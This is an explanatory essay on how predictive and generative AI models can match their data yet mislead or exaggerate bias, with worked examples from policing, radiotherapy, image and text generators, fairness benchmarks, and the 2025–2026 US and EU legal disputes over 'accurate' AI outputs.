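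Suppose two districts have the same amount of drug crime, but police usually record 60 offenses a month in one and 40 in the other. The model predicts more recorded crime in the first district, so extra officers go there and record 72. Every additional offense they record is real, and the prediction has come true. The model would score well against the new police records, even though its predictions are not a reliable guide to which district has more crime.

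The Oakland study was a simulation and, as The Markup (2021) notes, did not use predictions PredPol had actually made for police. In Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, the company replied that it doesn't predict drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively. This is a good defense of the product against this example, but it also implies that a prediction can match police records and still be a bad guide to crime. In predictive policing experiments in Los Angeles, the racial makeup of arrests did not differ significantly between the treatment and control conditions. That is some evidence that the software did not make disparities worse there, but software that preserved an existing disparity would have produced the same result.

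In the Oakland example, one could still blame the police records, but an accurate prediction can lead to harm even when the label is true and measures exactly what the user cares about, such as whether a patient survived. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumor is growing, then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, who are those with slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would have benefited.

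Suppose there are 100 patients, half with each kind of tumor, and the hospital used to treat them all with radiotherapy. Patients with slow-growing tumors have a 70% chance of surviving six months with or without it. Those with fast-growing tumors have a 50% chance with it and a 30% chance without it. After the hospital starts using the model, ten more patients die within six months, but the model now looks better at telling survivors from non-survivors. In medicine, this ability is called discrimination. A common measure of it is the chance that a model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counting as half. This measure rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because untreated patients with fast-growing tumors are dying as the model predicted.

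A calibration check would reveal a change, because the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors and only 30% survived. But good calibration doesn't show that the model is helping patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after the hospital starts using it to choose treatments, using it has made no difference to outcomes. Either no patient's treatment changed, or it changed only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. And if the hospital retrained its model on the new records, the model would predict 30% and look well calibrated, even though the hospital's own policy caused the low survival rate.

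A useful model may even become less accurate when people act on its predictions. Suppose doctors give effective drugs to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, and their actual risk falls from 20% to 10%. The model will seem to have overestimated their risk, and it will be worse at distinguishing them from people whose risk was always 5%. A hospital that judged the model only by its accuracy might withdraw it even though it had helped prevent heart attacks.

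These formal results assume that the model uses one yes-or-no feature and that the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. Using simulations rather than patient records, the researchers found that harmful self-fulfilling predictions could occur without extreme treatment effects. They recommend giving randomly chosen caregivers access to a model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose caregivers don't have access.

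The danger is greater for groups that have received worse care in the past. An accurate model will predict worse outcomes for them, and if doctors respond by withholding a scarce treatment that works, more patients in these groups will die, and their deaths will appear to confirm the model. To decide whom to treat, doctors need to know each patient's chances with the treatment and without it. In the radiotherapy example, the chances are 50% with treatment and 30% without it for fast-growing tumors, and 70% either way for slow-growing ones. A hospital that had these figures would have treated the patients it left out because of its model's predictions.

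## Do language and image models copy bias or exaggerate it?

If someone asks a generative model, which writes text or makes images, for a picture of a doctor, a man and a woman are both acceptable answers. The model can go wrong only in how often it produces each, so nobody can check a single picture the way doctors can check a prediction of six-month survival, by waiting six months.

Language and image models still learn by matching their data. A language model learns to give a high probability to the word that comes next in its training text, and an image model learns to produce pictures like those that accompany similar captions. Companies usually then train the model further, for example to follow instructions, and this can change the proportions it learned from the data.

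Suppose men are 80% of the doctors in a model's training pictures but 60% of real doctors. A schoolbook publisher wants half the doctors in its books to be women. A model that draws men 80% of the time matches its data, one that draws them 60% of the time matches the profession, and one that draws them 50% of the time meets the publisher's goal. A model that draws men 95% of the time does none of these, and its makers can't defend it by saying it only copies its data.

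A model can also learn the right proportions and then produce the wrong ones. Language models usually run with a setting called temperature, T, which changes how strongly the software favors likelier words:

odds of "he" in the output = (odds of "he" in the model)^(1/T)

Suppose the model gives "he" a probability of 60% and "she" 40% when referring to a doctor. A temperature of 1 leaves "he" at 60%, but a temperature of 0.3 raises it to 79%, and a temperature near zero makes the model choose "he" almost every time.

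### Word associations and labeled photographs

Early evidence suggested that models copy bias. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan studied word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. Their test measures how similar two words' lists are, as *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019) explains. They found that the association between women's names and an occupation tracked women's share of that job in US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. The embeddings also reproduced biases that psychologists had found in people, according to *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018). Caliskan and colleagues concluded that text contains "accurate imprints of our historic biases" (quoted in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, 2019).

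However, an embedding can track the real figures without matching them. If it doubled every gap between men and women, its associations would still rise and fall with those figures.

A more famous result from the same period is the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker", which Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found in embeddings in 2016. In *The Bias Dilemma*, Deery and Bailey (2022) repeat a warning that some programs for completing such analogies cannot return a word from the question. These programs can never answer "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor", even if the embedding is unbiased.

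The first clear evidence of exaggeration came from a program that labels photographs. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained it on a collection in which each picture has a recorded activity and a recorded person doing it. For each activity they calculated

bias toward men = pictures with a man / (pictures with a man + pictures with a woman)

They then compared this figure in the training pictures with the same figure in the program's labels for new pictures from the same collection. Men were 33% of the cooks in the training pictures but only 16% in the program's labels. Men's share fell from 40% to 12% among people serving, and rose from 88% to 100% among people tuning something.

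Researchers call this bias amplification. It averaged five percentage points across activities, and about seven for those in which one sex made up at least 70% of the people. But only 46% of the activities showed any amplification. One likely cause is that the program always picks the most probable answer, even when a picture is unclear, which is also why PULSE turned cats into dogs.

A program that turns a 33% share of men among cooks into 16% fails the fidelity standard, which its defenders would choose. Zhao and colleagues used the same standard to repair it. They adjusted the program's scores, aiming to bring the share of men in each activity within five points of the share in the training data. This cut the average amplification by 40.5% with almost no loss of accuracy, though men still made up only 20% of the cooks. The goal was 33%, not 50%, so even someone who thinks a model should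 only match its data has reason to want this repair.

### A record that is already distorted

A model that copies its training data perfectly can still misrepresent the world if the data do. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, tested this with age, because a person's age is a matter of fact. US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce. Yet women appeared younger than men across nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, YouTube and other sources. In sales jobs, women were older than men in every census year examined, but Google Images showed the men as older.

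The same pattern appeared in nine language models. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, social categories that seemed more male also tended to seem older. The correlation was 0.87 across 3,495 categories, such as "intern" and "chairman of the board".

Guilbeault and colleagues also had ChatGPT write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using men's and women's names matched for popularity and apparent age. On average, the women on these résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 fewer years of experience. When ChatGPT then scored the résumés, it gave older applicants higher scores, and scores rose more with age for men than for women. Young women scored higher than young men, so the bias did not always favor men.

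The researchers say that ChatGPT amplifies the bias, but they use the word differently from Zhao and colleagues because they compared its outputs with the census, not with its training text. Their results show that ChatGPT failed to match the world, but the 1.6-year gap could be larger or smaller than the one in its training text, or the same size.

The distortion can in turn affect what people believe. In an experiment with 459 Americans, guesses about the age of an occupation's workers were 5.5 years lower on average among those who had looked up a picture of a woman in that occupation than among those who had looked up a picture of a man.

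### Newer image and text generators

Most tests of commercial models have the same limit, because the companies don't publish their training data. Researchers use labor statistics instead.

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of image models. Men appeared in 76% of the pictures. Compared with the US workforce, women were underrepresented by an average of 27 percentage points in the oldest version, 31 in the third and 20 in the newest. Women are 48% of American scientists but made up between 1% and 18% of the scientists in the pictures.

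The models shifted most occupations toward men, including those that people associate with women. Women are 74% of the teachers in the workforce figures but were only 17% of those that the second version drew. "Exaggeration" is therefore not quite the right word for these results, since exaggerating the stereotype would have made nearly all the teachers women.

Gupta and Brown used a program called DeepFace to identify the sex of each face. It agreed with a human reviewer on 48 of 50 pictures. But *FACT-OR-FAIR* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepFace got about 21% wrong in a sample of 100 pictures from other image generators. The main finding would hold even at that error rate. If every error had labelled a woman as a man, about 62% of the second version's teachers would still have been men, compared with 26% of real teachers.

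Commercial image models can lean toward opposite genders. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, asked two of them for photorealistic pictures of "a person", "someone", "an individual" and "a human being", 400 times each. DeepFace, a face-analysis tool, classified 93.7% of the people from Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image as women and 70.6% of those from OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 as men. OpenAI's model produced men 99% of the time for "a human being" but women 73% of the time for "someone". About 96% of the people from each model were white.

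About half of all people are women and most are not white, so neither model represents humanity accurately. The models' opposite results for sex are also hard to explain by society's record alone. Each company chose its own data and further training, and at least one company's choices led to a split between the sexes that was far from even.

For text, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, collected over 1.5 million profiles of imaginary workers in 41 American occupations from GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium. They separated a general shift toward a group from the exaggeration of existing differences. In simplified form, their method fits

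log-odds of the group's share in the profiles = α + β × log-odds of its real share

A positive α means the model overrepresents the group in general, and a β above 1 means it exaggerates. If α is 0 and β is 2, an occupation that is 70% women becomes 84% women in the profiles, and one that is 30% women becomes 16%.

All four models exaggerated gender differences in this way, usually by giving nearly everyone in an occupation the same sex. The profiles varied more in race than in sex, but still less than the real workforce, and almost all housekeepers were Hispanic. Overall, white workers were underrepresented by 31 percentage points and Black workers by nine, while Hispanic and Asian workers were overrepresented. Part of the 31-point gap may come from how workers were counted, because the official statistics count a white Hispanic worker in both categories, whereas the models usually gave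 each person only one.

These comparisons are with the workforce, not the training data, but they also suggest that the models don't reproduce their data faithfully. The housekeepers in a large body of text are unlikely to be nearly all Hispanic, so a model that makes nearly all housekeepers Hispanic has probably lost variety that its data contained.

Other tests found little gender gap. In *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025), language models wrote stories about people in 25 occupations, and the numbers of female and male characters differed by about 2%, with slightly more women. The study's ideal is 12 women and 12 men in every occupation. In an occupation where most workers are women, an even split meets that standard of equality but doesn't match the actual workforce.

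The form of the request may explain some of the disagreement. For *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026), Kazemi, Popli and colleagues asked 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks, on a scale from −2 (almost always men) to +2 (almost always women). They put the same question to eight language models, including GPT-5.1. The five general-purpose models' answers had an average correlation of 0.81 with people's.

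They then asked the models for scripts and other media about a person doing each task, and scored a male lead as −2 and a female lead as +2. The average moved 0.72 points toward men. The models' stories came close to the male share that studies of film and television have found, which is about 75% and would score −1 on this scale.

So the same model can give a fairly accurate answer about who does a job and then write a story that casts men too often. Each may accurately reflect a different part of the training data, since encyclopedias and film scripts record different things. The test can't establish this, because the researchers had no access to most of the training data and ran the models at a temperature of 0.3, which can widen a gap by itself. Outside the United States, the shift was large in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba but small in English, so an English-only test would have missed most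 of it.

Kazemi and colleagues also tried instructions meant to reduce the shift. The instructions moved the results in the right direction, but some overcorrected toward women and took the stories further from what people in each country had said.

### When treating groups alike is the error

Huang and colleagues describe a more conspicuous mistake of this kind by Google. In February 2024, users found that its Gemini model drew Black Vikings and Asian Nazis they had not asked for, and Google suspended the service.

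A varied set of faces is a reasonable response to "draw a doctor", but a picture of a German soldier in 1943 depicts a particular time and place. The Gemini pictures were historically inaccurate, and they can't be justified as showing how the world should be, since hardly anyone thinks Nazi Germany's army ought to have been diverse. They left out a real difference, whereas a model that draws only male scientists exaggerates one.

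In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) trace such errors to a failure to separate fair distinctions from prejudice. They reviewed 37 earlier fairness tests for language models and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them by treating all groups identically. Treating groups differently is sometimes correct. The American military draft has applied only to men, and a synagogue may consider religion when hiring a director to plan its policies.

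Wang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of test. A descriptive test checks a model's grasp of facts, such as which group is overrepresented in an occupation. A normative test checks its value judgments, such as which of two insults is more harmful. A correlation test measures what a model associates with each group, for example by having it complete "The woman worked as", without specifying whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. The request "Draw a doctor" leaves the same thing unspecified. For such requests, Wang and colleagues favor letting the user choose, as Google Translate now does by offering both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for the Turkish sentence.

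They wrote 16,000 descriptive and normative questions. In half of them the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats the groups alike. They gave each model two scores:

difference awareness = A / 1,000

contextual awareness = A / (A + F)

In each set of 2,000 questions, A is how often the model picked the right group when the groups differed, and F is how often it picked a group when it should have treated them alike. A model that always picks a group, and picks the right one whenever the groups differ, scores a perfect 1 for difference awareness but 0.5 for contextual awareness.

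GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness tests, but seldom above 0.75 on the new questions. Telling models to be unbiased reduced their difference awareness in nearly every case. Some models correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but after being told to be fair, they answered that neither sex was.

That is strong evidence against blanket instructions, at least where the question is factual. The normative questions are more debatable. One is whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black or white Americans as management analysts, and "Black Americans" is scored as correct. An opponent of affirmative action would score it differently. Wang and colleagues accept this and let users choose which sets of questions to apply.

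Later work suggests that models can draw more of these distinctions than their first answers show. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, on only the normative questions. They had each model first decide whether the situation called for treating the groups differently, then answer. This method scored highest on difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set, even though one rival method included worked examples from the test itself. But a model can also raise this score by picking a group every time, so the gain doesn't by itself prove better judgment. Zhang and colleagues also found that correcting a model's first step did not always improve its final answer.

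Huang and colleagues separate facts from fairness in another way. They asked models which group had the highest or lowest figure for each of 19 American statistics, such as employment and crime rates. They also wrote everyday scenarios in which the statistic should not decide the answer. In one, a security guard must judge which of four people is least likely to have been involved in a recent shoplifting, knowing only their name, age, sex and race. A fair model should pick at random.

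They prove that no model can be fully factual and fully even-handed on the same questions. With two options, if a model gives the factual answer a share a of the time, its score for evenness can be at most

−a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂ (1 − a)

This is 1 when a is 50%, about 0.47 when a is 90%, and 0 when a is 100%. But a model can be factual on one set of questions and even-handed on another. GPT-4o correctly answered 96% of the factual questions about sex and scored 98 out of 100 for fairness in the scenarios. It correctly answered only 55% of the factual questions about race.

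The fairness score also rewards a model for giving the same mix of people whether the request is for the highest or the lowest group, and this alone can earn a perfect score. An image model that drew a man every time would count as perfectly fair between the sexes, so the high fairness scores of several image models are hard to interpret.

### Deery and Bailey's dilemma

The philosopher Oisín Deery and the data scientist Katherine Bailey argue that removing bias from language models has a moral drawback as well as a benefit. They call an output descriptively accurate if it matches how things are in some relevant respect, and normatively correct if it matches how things ought to be. Their example is an imaginary camera, the iBlur, that blurs anything morally objectionable and so would be useless for identifying a robber.

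Developers face a dilemma, because removing bias from an accurate model may hide facts that people need in order to notice and correct an injustice, while leaving it in helps the bias spread. Deery and Bailey use "amplify" for this spread, in which a model's outputs reach more people, whose writing then trains later models. They think developers must weigh the harms case by case, and that it is usually better to control a system's outputs than to alter the underlying model. For example, speech-recognition software should transcribe a sexist remark exactly, but a chatbot asked for marriage advice should not offer the same remark as its answer.

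They say the dilemma arises only if a model is accurate and its outputs are biased *because* it is accurate. Much of the evidence does not meet that condition, and in those cases developers do not have to choose between accuracy and reducing bias. When Zhao and colleagues' program labeled only 16% of cooks as men, moving the figure toward 33% made it both less biased and more faithful to its data. Stable Diffusion would likewise match the real workforce more closely if it drew more female teachers.

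Accuracy also depends on what the model is supposed to describe. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued in 2021 that web text leaves out marginalized people, so models trained on it do not reflect the world as it is. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg replied that reflecting the language used in the training text is at least as valid a goal. A model can meet Goldberg's standard and still get a fact wrong. Deery and Bailey used Google Translate to turn "Did you meet John's brother? He is a nurse" into Turkish and back, and the nurse became "she". The pronoun fits a common pattern in how people write about nurses, but it is a mistranslation, and correcting it would not hide any fact about society.

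Where a model is accurate, removing bias can make it less accurate, depending on the method. The models that Wang and colleagues tested with blanket instructions stopped reporting true differences, which is the loss that Deery and Bailey fear. But the models in Kazemi and colleagues' study could answer a factual question about an occupation and write a story about it as separate tasks, so a developer could make the stories' main characters more varied without changing the factual answers. This supports the advice to control outputs and makes the dilemma less severe than it first appears.

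The conflict between showing a disparity accurately and not reinforcing a stereotype is hardest to avoid when one output has to do both. In 2018 women were 5% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies, and Google changed its image search for "CEO" to show a higher proportion of them. Deery and Bailey doubt that the original results were accurate. But if they had been, the change would have made the disparity harder to see, while leaving the results alone would have kept suggesting that chief executives are men. A search page has room to show a mixed set of pictures with the 5% figure beside them, but a schoolbook publisher using a single illustration has to choose which purpose it should serve.

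## Who decides what counts as an accurate output

A schoolbook publisher can decide what a picture of a chief executive should show. Companies that sell AI systems have less freedom, because governments set some requirements for their products. In the United States, the federal government and Colorado have come into conflict over whether a ban on discrimination makes AI outputs less accurate.

### From a purchasing rule to a fight over state law

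On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It barred federal agencies from buying AI models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", according to *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. The order listed ideas the administration objects to, including unconscious bias and systemic racism. Three digital-rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), oppose most of what followed but accept that this order may well be lawful, because a government can generally choose what speech to adopt when it buys something.

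Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, went beyond purchasing to target state laws. In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI regulations (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). The order said that Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might "force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. It gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs".

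Colorado's law, passed in 2024, never took effect. It would have required companies that build or use AI for important decisions, such as those about jobs and loans, to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Companies using such systems would also have had to write a risk-management policy and assess each system's impact. Moriarty points out that the law did not expressly require anyone to put ideological bias into a model.

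On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring developers to discriminate. A federal court paused enforcement without ruling on that argument, and in May the legislature replaced the law.

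Colorado's replacement AI law, which applies from January 1, 2027, imposes no separate duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains that the law instead applies the state's existing discrimination laws to automated decisions in seven areas, including education, employment and lending. Companies must tell people before using such a system on them. Anyone who gets an adverse decision can correct inaccurate data and ask for a human to review the decision. A developer is not liable if a customer uses its product in a way the developer did not intend.

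These changes did not satisfy the FTC. On July 1, 2026, almost four months after its deadline, it voted 2–0 to publish a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, in which it said that Colorado's new law "poses many of the same concerns" as the old one. At the end of August, the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the statement as a proposal. Even a final version would only describe how the FTC interprets existing law, and courts would not have to agree.

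### The FTC's argument

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's decisions. The FTC applies this to AI as follows:

1. AI companies represent, through their advertising and by selling tools for solving problems, that their systems aim for the best output that current technology allows.
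2. Users therefore reasonably expect accuracy unless the company tells them otherwise.
3. A company that deliberately steers outputs toward some other goal, without telling users, is likely to deceive them.
4. Trying to comply with a state law does not excuse the deception.
5. If a state law requires a company to deceive its customers, it conflicts with the FTC Act, and the federal law prevails.

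The FTC's main example of steering is a company that secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions in order to correct "historical injustices". To support line 1, the FTC quotes advertisements, such as xAI's description of its chatbot Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". To support line 2, it cites a figure that over 90% of users do no further fact-checking, which PPC Land traces to a Forbes column about research by Anthropic. The figure is some evidence that people rely on AI but weak evidence of what they expect, since they may also skip checking because little depends on the answer. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) cites surveys that found widespread distrust of AI.

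Not every false output is illegal under this argument. Models sometimes make up facts because of their technical limits. The FTC does not count these "hallucinations" as deception, though a company may not mislead people about how often they happen. A company has not deceived anyone if its chatbot gets the date of a battle wrong because of such a limit, but it probably has if it trained the chatbot to give the wrong date and hid this from users.

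Disclosure is a defense. FTC (2026), the commission's announcement of the proposal, stresses *undisclosed* objectives, and a company can change what users expect by telling them that its system puts another goal first. A sentence buried in the terms of service would not be enough. The further a system departs from what users would otherwise expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be. Steptoe, another law firm, thinks a company could use such a notice to comply with both the FTC Act and Colorado's law.

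Moriarty, who advised the FTC's previous chair, objects that if a company can obey Colorado's law and tell its users so, Colorado is not forcing it to deceive anyone, and line 5 does not apply. That leaves the FTC with the weaker argument that the state law is an obstacle to what Congress wanted to achieve. The FTC's current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called the legal doctrine behind that argument "incoherent" when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

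### Which accuracy the FTC means

The FTC uses more than one sense of accuracy. In a passage quoted by TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, it says that "truth and accuracy are in many cases implicit objectives in requests" to AI systems, so an accurate output is a true one. Elsewhere it describes an output that "faithfully and accurately achieves users' stated objectives", which is closer to the software engineers' idea that a correct program meets its users' needs and expectations, even unstated ones. The two senses agree when a user asks for the date of a battle, but only the second is much use when a user asks for a story about a nurse.

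The FTC's argument about Colorado also depends on the assumption that a model's output was more accurate before its developer changed it to avoid discrimination. Pedro Domingos assumed the same about debiasing, but the assumption can be false if a hiring model learned from prejudiced managers' decisions.

Suppose St George's had bought its admissions program from a supplier that quietly removed the 15-point penalty for non-European names. The program would be better at choosing future doctors, but the supplier would have steered it away from the panel's gradings. Under the FTC's theory, the supplier would therefore seem to be at greater risk than if it had left the penalty in. The FTC could reply that removing the penalty served the user's objective, because the school wanted to select on merit. That is a good reply, but it means that a law against discrimination needn't make such a program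 less accurate.

For chatbots, it is often unclear what the reference answer should be. Public Knowledge and its co-signers say that accuracy is easy to understand for a medical classifier with reliable labels, harder for a program that evaluates job applications, and incoherent for a language model's behavior as a whole. They add that, in the strictest technical sense, a language model is accurate if it matches the probabilities of words in its training text. A model with this kind of accuracy, which is fidelity to the text, can still give false answers.

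In its critique *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), the law firm ZwillGen describes asking three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. All of them named Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King. ChatGPT's other choice was Albert Einstein, while Claude and Gemini chose Henry Ford. None of these answers is wrong, so the FTC could not use them to show that a company had made its output "worse".

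The demonstration is less helpful for questions of fact. Google's Gemini once drew Black Vikings without being asked to. If a company deliberately made its model vary people's race in historical pictures while advertising those pictures as accurate, the FTC's theory would fit the case well. The pictures could be compared with the historical record, and users would not have received what they asked for.

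### What the commenters dispute

Civil-rights and consumer groups reject the idea that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. In the National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, Odette Williamson says that testing AI systems and removing bias "make systems more accurate, not less". The Lawyers' Committee, writing with eight other organizations, calls bias "itself a source of inaccurate AI outputs". It describes a hypothetical program that approves white tenants and rejects Black tenants in similar circumstances, and says it would be bizarre to call fixing the program deceptive.

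The ACLU (2026) reports that LinkedIn's candidate-recommendation algorithm promoted men over women because men looked for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. ZwillGen adds that early facial-recognition systems, trained mostly on white men, worked well for them and worse for other people. Better training data reduced the bias by reducing the errors.

The original output was wrong for some people in all these cases, so the critics have chosen examples that favor their side. When the labels are true and groups differ in the outcome that matters, forcing equal results can reduce accuracy, as the research on pretrial release found. Williamson's statement is therefore too general, and so is the FTC's suggestion that changing outputs to avoid a disparate impact suppresses accuracy.

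The Lawyers' Committee also doubts that automated systems can reliably predict human behavior. If they can't, the FTC has no reason to presume that an unaltered score is accurate. But removing bias from an unreliable score would not make it reliable, and the employer or landlord might do better not to use the score.

Other objections concern who should judge accuracy. Public Knowledge and its co-signers think the First Amendment bars an agency from making newspapers change their editorial practices or print a prominent disclaimer on the grounds that they claim to report the truth. They think it protects chatbots in the same way. They also warn that a future FTC could use the same power to enforce its own views on climate science or vaccines.

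The ACLU agrees that companies' choices about what chatbots say are protected speech, but it does not extend this protection to decisions about who gets a job or a home. Discrimination in those decisions is conduct, and the government has long regulated it. On this view, Colorado can regulate a hiring program, but the FTC cannot police a chatbot's opinions about history.

The FTC concedes that reasonable consumers would not expect an AI system to produce content that the First Amendment clearly does not protect. The ACLU then argues that, because discriminatory hiring is not protected either, consumers would not expect a hiring program to discriminate illegally. This argument is convincing for a program that rejects women because they are women, but less so for a program whose results differ between groups, because such a difference is not always illegal.

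Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agree with the FTC about Colorado but reject its remedy. In *Comments of the R Street Institute* (2026), they say Colorado overstepped by requiring companies to put preferred demographic outcomes ahead of accuracy. But they argue that companies have a right to give their own products an ideology, and that under the proposal the FTC would have to decide whether each model's outputs matched its maker's stated ideology. They say more than 1,800 AI-related laws are pending across the country, most in the states, and that Congress should replace this patchwork with a national framework. The ACLU and R Street both oppose the FTC's proposal, but they disagree about the state law that prompted it.

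Moriarty reads the proposal more narrowly, as covering claims about models, not the models' output. Suppose a company advertises a chatbot as politically neutral but secretly instructs it to favor one party. The FTC could compare the advertisement with the instructions without deciding which party was right. This answers Purnell and Thierer when a company has made an explicit promise. But the FTC also relies on an implied promise of accuracy, and it may have to decide which answer was accurate to show that a company broke that promise.

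There is more agreement about ordinary consumer protection. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national-security think tank, opens *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) by saying that the integrity of AI systems becomes a consumer-protection issue as people rely on them for information. The ACLU wants the FTC to pursue false advertising about AI and has asked it to investigate one company's claims about its employment tests. Public Knowledge and its co-signers suggest that the government might lawfully require companies to publish facts such as the standing instructions they give their models, but they object to making a company declare that it has put ideology above accuracy, because this would force the company to endorse the government's description of its values.

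### Why matching past decisions is no defense to discrimination

American employment law considers how a hiring rule affects applicants. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers at a much higher rate than white workers, and the company had not shown that they measured ability to do the work. The Supreme Court held that the requirements were illegal even without an intent to discriminate. Congress wrote this disparate-impact principle into statute in 1991.

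Suppose an employer trains a screening program on its managers' past decisions, and the program passes a larger share of men than of women. A court would consider up to three questions:

1. Have the applicants shown that the program causes the gap?
2. If so, can the employer show that the program is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity"?
3. If it can, have the applicants identified another method that would serve the employer's needs with less effect on women, and has the employer refused to adopt it?

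A hiring model's high agreement with managers' past choices doesn't by itself show that it selects good workers, because the managers may have chosen people for reasons unrelated to the job. In *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), an employer defended its tests with a study comparing employees' scores with their supervisors' rankings of them. The Supreme Court found the study inadequate, partly because nobody could tell what standards the supervisors had used. An employer that relies on a learned model needs evidence that the people the model selects do the job better.

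Whether an equally useful but less discriminatory alternative exists matters more for machine learning than it did for paper tests. D'Amour and colleagues showed that one training process can produce many models that have similar accuracy but treat groups differently, so such an alternative may be easy to find.

Disparate-impact law lets an employer keep using the program in the example, despite the gap, if it accurately measures a skill the job needs and no suitable alternative exists. The 1991 statute also forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cutoffs, because of race or sex. It is therefore wrong to claim that the law compels false results. The FTC's worry about pressure is more reasonable, since proving that a program is job related can be expensive, and a cautious company might quietly equalize its results instead.

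In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but the order did not repeal the statute or stop workers from suing. In the best-known case about AI, *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells software for screening applicants, after employers that used it rejected him for over 100 jobs. In 2024 a federal court in California let the disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday could be acting as the employers' agent. In May 2025 it let an age-discrimination claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, but the first makes it harder for a supplier to argue that only its customers are responsible.

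### Europe's duty to examine the data

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act regulates the training data of "high-risk" systems, which include many programs that screen job applicants, decide admissions or assess creditworthiness. Providers must examine the data for biases that could harm people's fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. Given the system's intended purpose, the data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

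The duties in Article 10 apply to the test data as well as the training data, so a provider that only checked whether its model matched a prejudiced panel's labels would not have met them. But the article doesn't set a maximum amount of bias or explain how to tell a prejudiced label from a fair one, so the provider still has to look for evidence outside the data.

The act originally set August 2, 2026 as the date when Article 10 would apply to systems such as hiring tools. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this until December 2, 2027 at the latest.

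### The requirement under each regime

| Rule | What it requires | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14319 | The model does not sacrifice accuracy to an ideological agenda | Federal agencies that buy AI |
| FTC proposal | The system pursues the goal its users expect, or the company clearly tells them otherwise | Consumers who rely on the system |
| US disparate-impact law | A hiring practice that disadvantages a group is job related and necessary, and the employer has not refused a suitable, less harmful alternative | Workers and job applicants |
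| Colorado's 2026 law | Companies give notice, offer human review and obey existing discrimination laws | People subject to automated decisions |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | The provider examines its data for harmful bias and acts on what it finds | People whom high-risk systems affect |

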